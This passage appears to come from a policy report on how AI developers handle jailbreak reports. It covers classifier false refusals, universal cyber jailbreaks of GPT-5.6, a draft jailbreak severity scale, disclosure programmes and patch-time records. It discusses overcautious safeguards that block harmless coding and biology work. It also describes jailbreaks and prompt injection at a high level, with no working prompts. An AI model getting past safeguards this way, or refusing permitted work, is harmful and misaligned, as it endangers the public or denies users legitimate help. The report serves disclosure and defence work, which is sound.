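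Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't give the size of the increase in its announcement. Even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose users send a million harmless coding requests a day, and attackers send 100 that use the technique. If the new classifier stops 99 of the attacks but wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of the harmless requests, it adds 1,000 mistaken refusals a day. That would be worthwhile if the attacks were dangerous, but not if the attackers could get the same help from another model.

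After the model returned, Moussouris similarly complained that overcautious safeguards block defenders and waste computing power, while the bugs remain in the software for someone else to find.

Anthropic later reduced false alarms in another subject, biology. It had released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use the model for other work while its researchers refined the classifier. In early August it introduced a classifier trained on more detailed rules about what to allow. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no rate. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic had taken two months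 to let through harmless questions about lab results and symptoms, which shows that a broad emergency block can be slow to undo.

### A broader jailbreak with milder consequences

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had more serious jailbreaks than Fable 5 but drew a milder response. At the government's request, OpenAI first released it only to a small group of partners, on 26 June. The White House approved a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched it publicly the next day, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's security policy newsletter. The system card published at launch revealed the universal cyber jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found.

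OpenAI says it tests again after blocking each reported jailbreak. But if the institute was right to expect similar jailbreaks to turn up, OpenAI had blocked individual jailbreaks without fully fixing the weakness behind them.

An outside retest matters because the company's final changes can go wrong. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version of GPT-5.5 kept the institute from checking OpenAI's fix.

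There are reasons for treating the two companies differently. The institute found the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks before the public launch, using access that ordinary attackers lack, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale. But a narrow jailbreak took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks, while much broader ones hardly delayed GPT-5.6. Governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

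### A scale for severity

Anthropic proposed one after the Fable 5 dispute, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
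- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or exploited something that would take a long time to patch. If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

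Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today scores zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that all the other models could do the same. That rating would be convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale, but measuring what an attacker gains is sensible whoever proposes it.

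A drawback is that one careless developer can lower everybody's scores. Suppose only one well-protected model can find a certain kind of vulnerability, so a jailbreak for it has a high capability gain. If another company then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the gain from the jailbreak falls to zero. That correctly measures what the jailbreak adds, but the public is in more danger than before, and the first developer has less reason to patch.

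The scale is also meant to determine how fast Anthropic responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks, the company promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has set no deadline for completing a fix at any level.

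### Who can report a jailbreak?

A developer can only patch the jailbreaks it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers often have no good way to report one. Both have found universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they have first-hand experience and a personal stake in how companies treat such researchers.

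In conventional software security, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

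Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, started after the Fable 5 dispute, is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but submissions are unpaid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the company treats cyber and biology so differently more because of outside pressure than because of the size of the risk.

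Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google's reason is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found. Both positions are defensible, because Google is talking about the underlying weakness and Barton-Cooper and Gleave are talking about particular techniques. But even if the weakness takes years to remove, that is no reason to refuse reports of techniques a company could block now.

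SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting safety problems. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. By August 2026, SpaceXAI had sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a danger could later help prove negligence.

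Well-connected organisations have an easier time reporting jailbreaks, but they have no guarantee of a fix. FAR.AI withheld the working details of the universal jailbreaks it announced in July 2026. Before publication it gave an unredacted report to the leading companies, and it offered the same report to governments and established security researchers on request. Google and SpaceXAI therefore had enough detail to start patching. Gleave's essay, published a few weeks later, mentions the jailbreaks but no fix for them. It describes FAR.AI's general experience as uneven, because companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, choose their own timetable and don't promise to act.

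A publication deadline may not be enough to get flaws fixed quickly. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of prompt injection flaws in AI products after giving the companies time to fix them. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that many were still unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but it also exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions in text, and it may be just as hard to eliminate.

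Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and let researchers publish after a limited delay. Conventional software has had a coordination centre of this kind since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre, though it can help only if the companies respond.

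### No systematic record of patch times

For ordinary software flaws, outsiders can often look up which version contained the fix. When the security company Wiz reported a flaw in six AI coding assistants in 2026, *Policy Pulse* listed the versions in which two of the companies had fixed it, along with the public identification number of each flaw. Jailbreaks have no equivalent register. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly companies respond, and want the independent body to publish how long fixes take for each model.

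The individual cases can't fill this gap, because they are far from typical. Anthropic fixed Amazon's jailbreak within 18 days of the export controls, but it had lost two products and the US government was waiting for an answer. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI became public because nobody dealt with it. The public wouldn't hear about a jailbreak that a company fixed in an afternoon, or one that a researcher reported under a non-disclosure agreement and the company ignored.

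A useful record of a jailbreak patch would need the dates of the report and the fix. It would also need to show whether the original prompt, reworded versions of it and other techniques that exploit the same weakness still worked some months later, and whether they worked on the next model. Finally, it would need the change in the refusal rate for harmless requests, because a company can patch a jailbreak quickly by blocking the whole subject.
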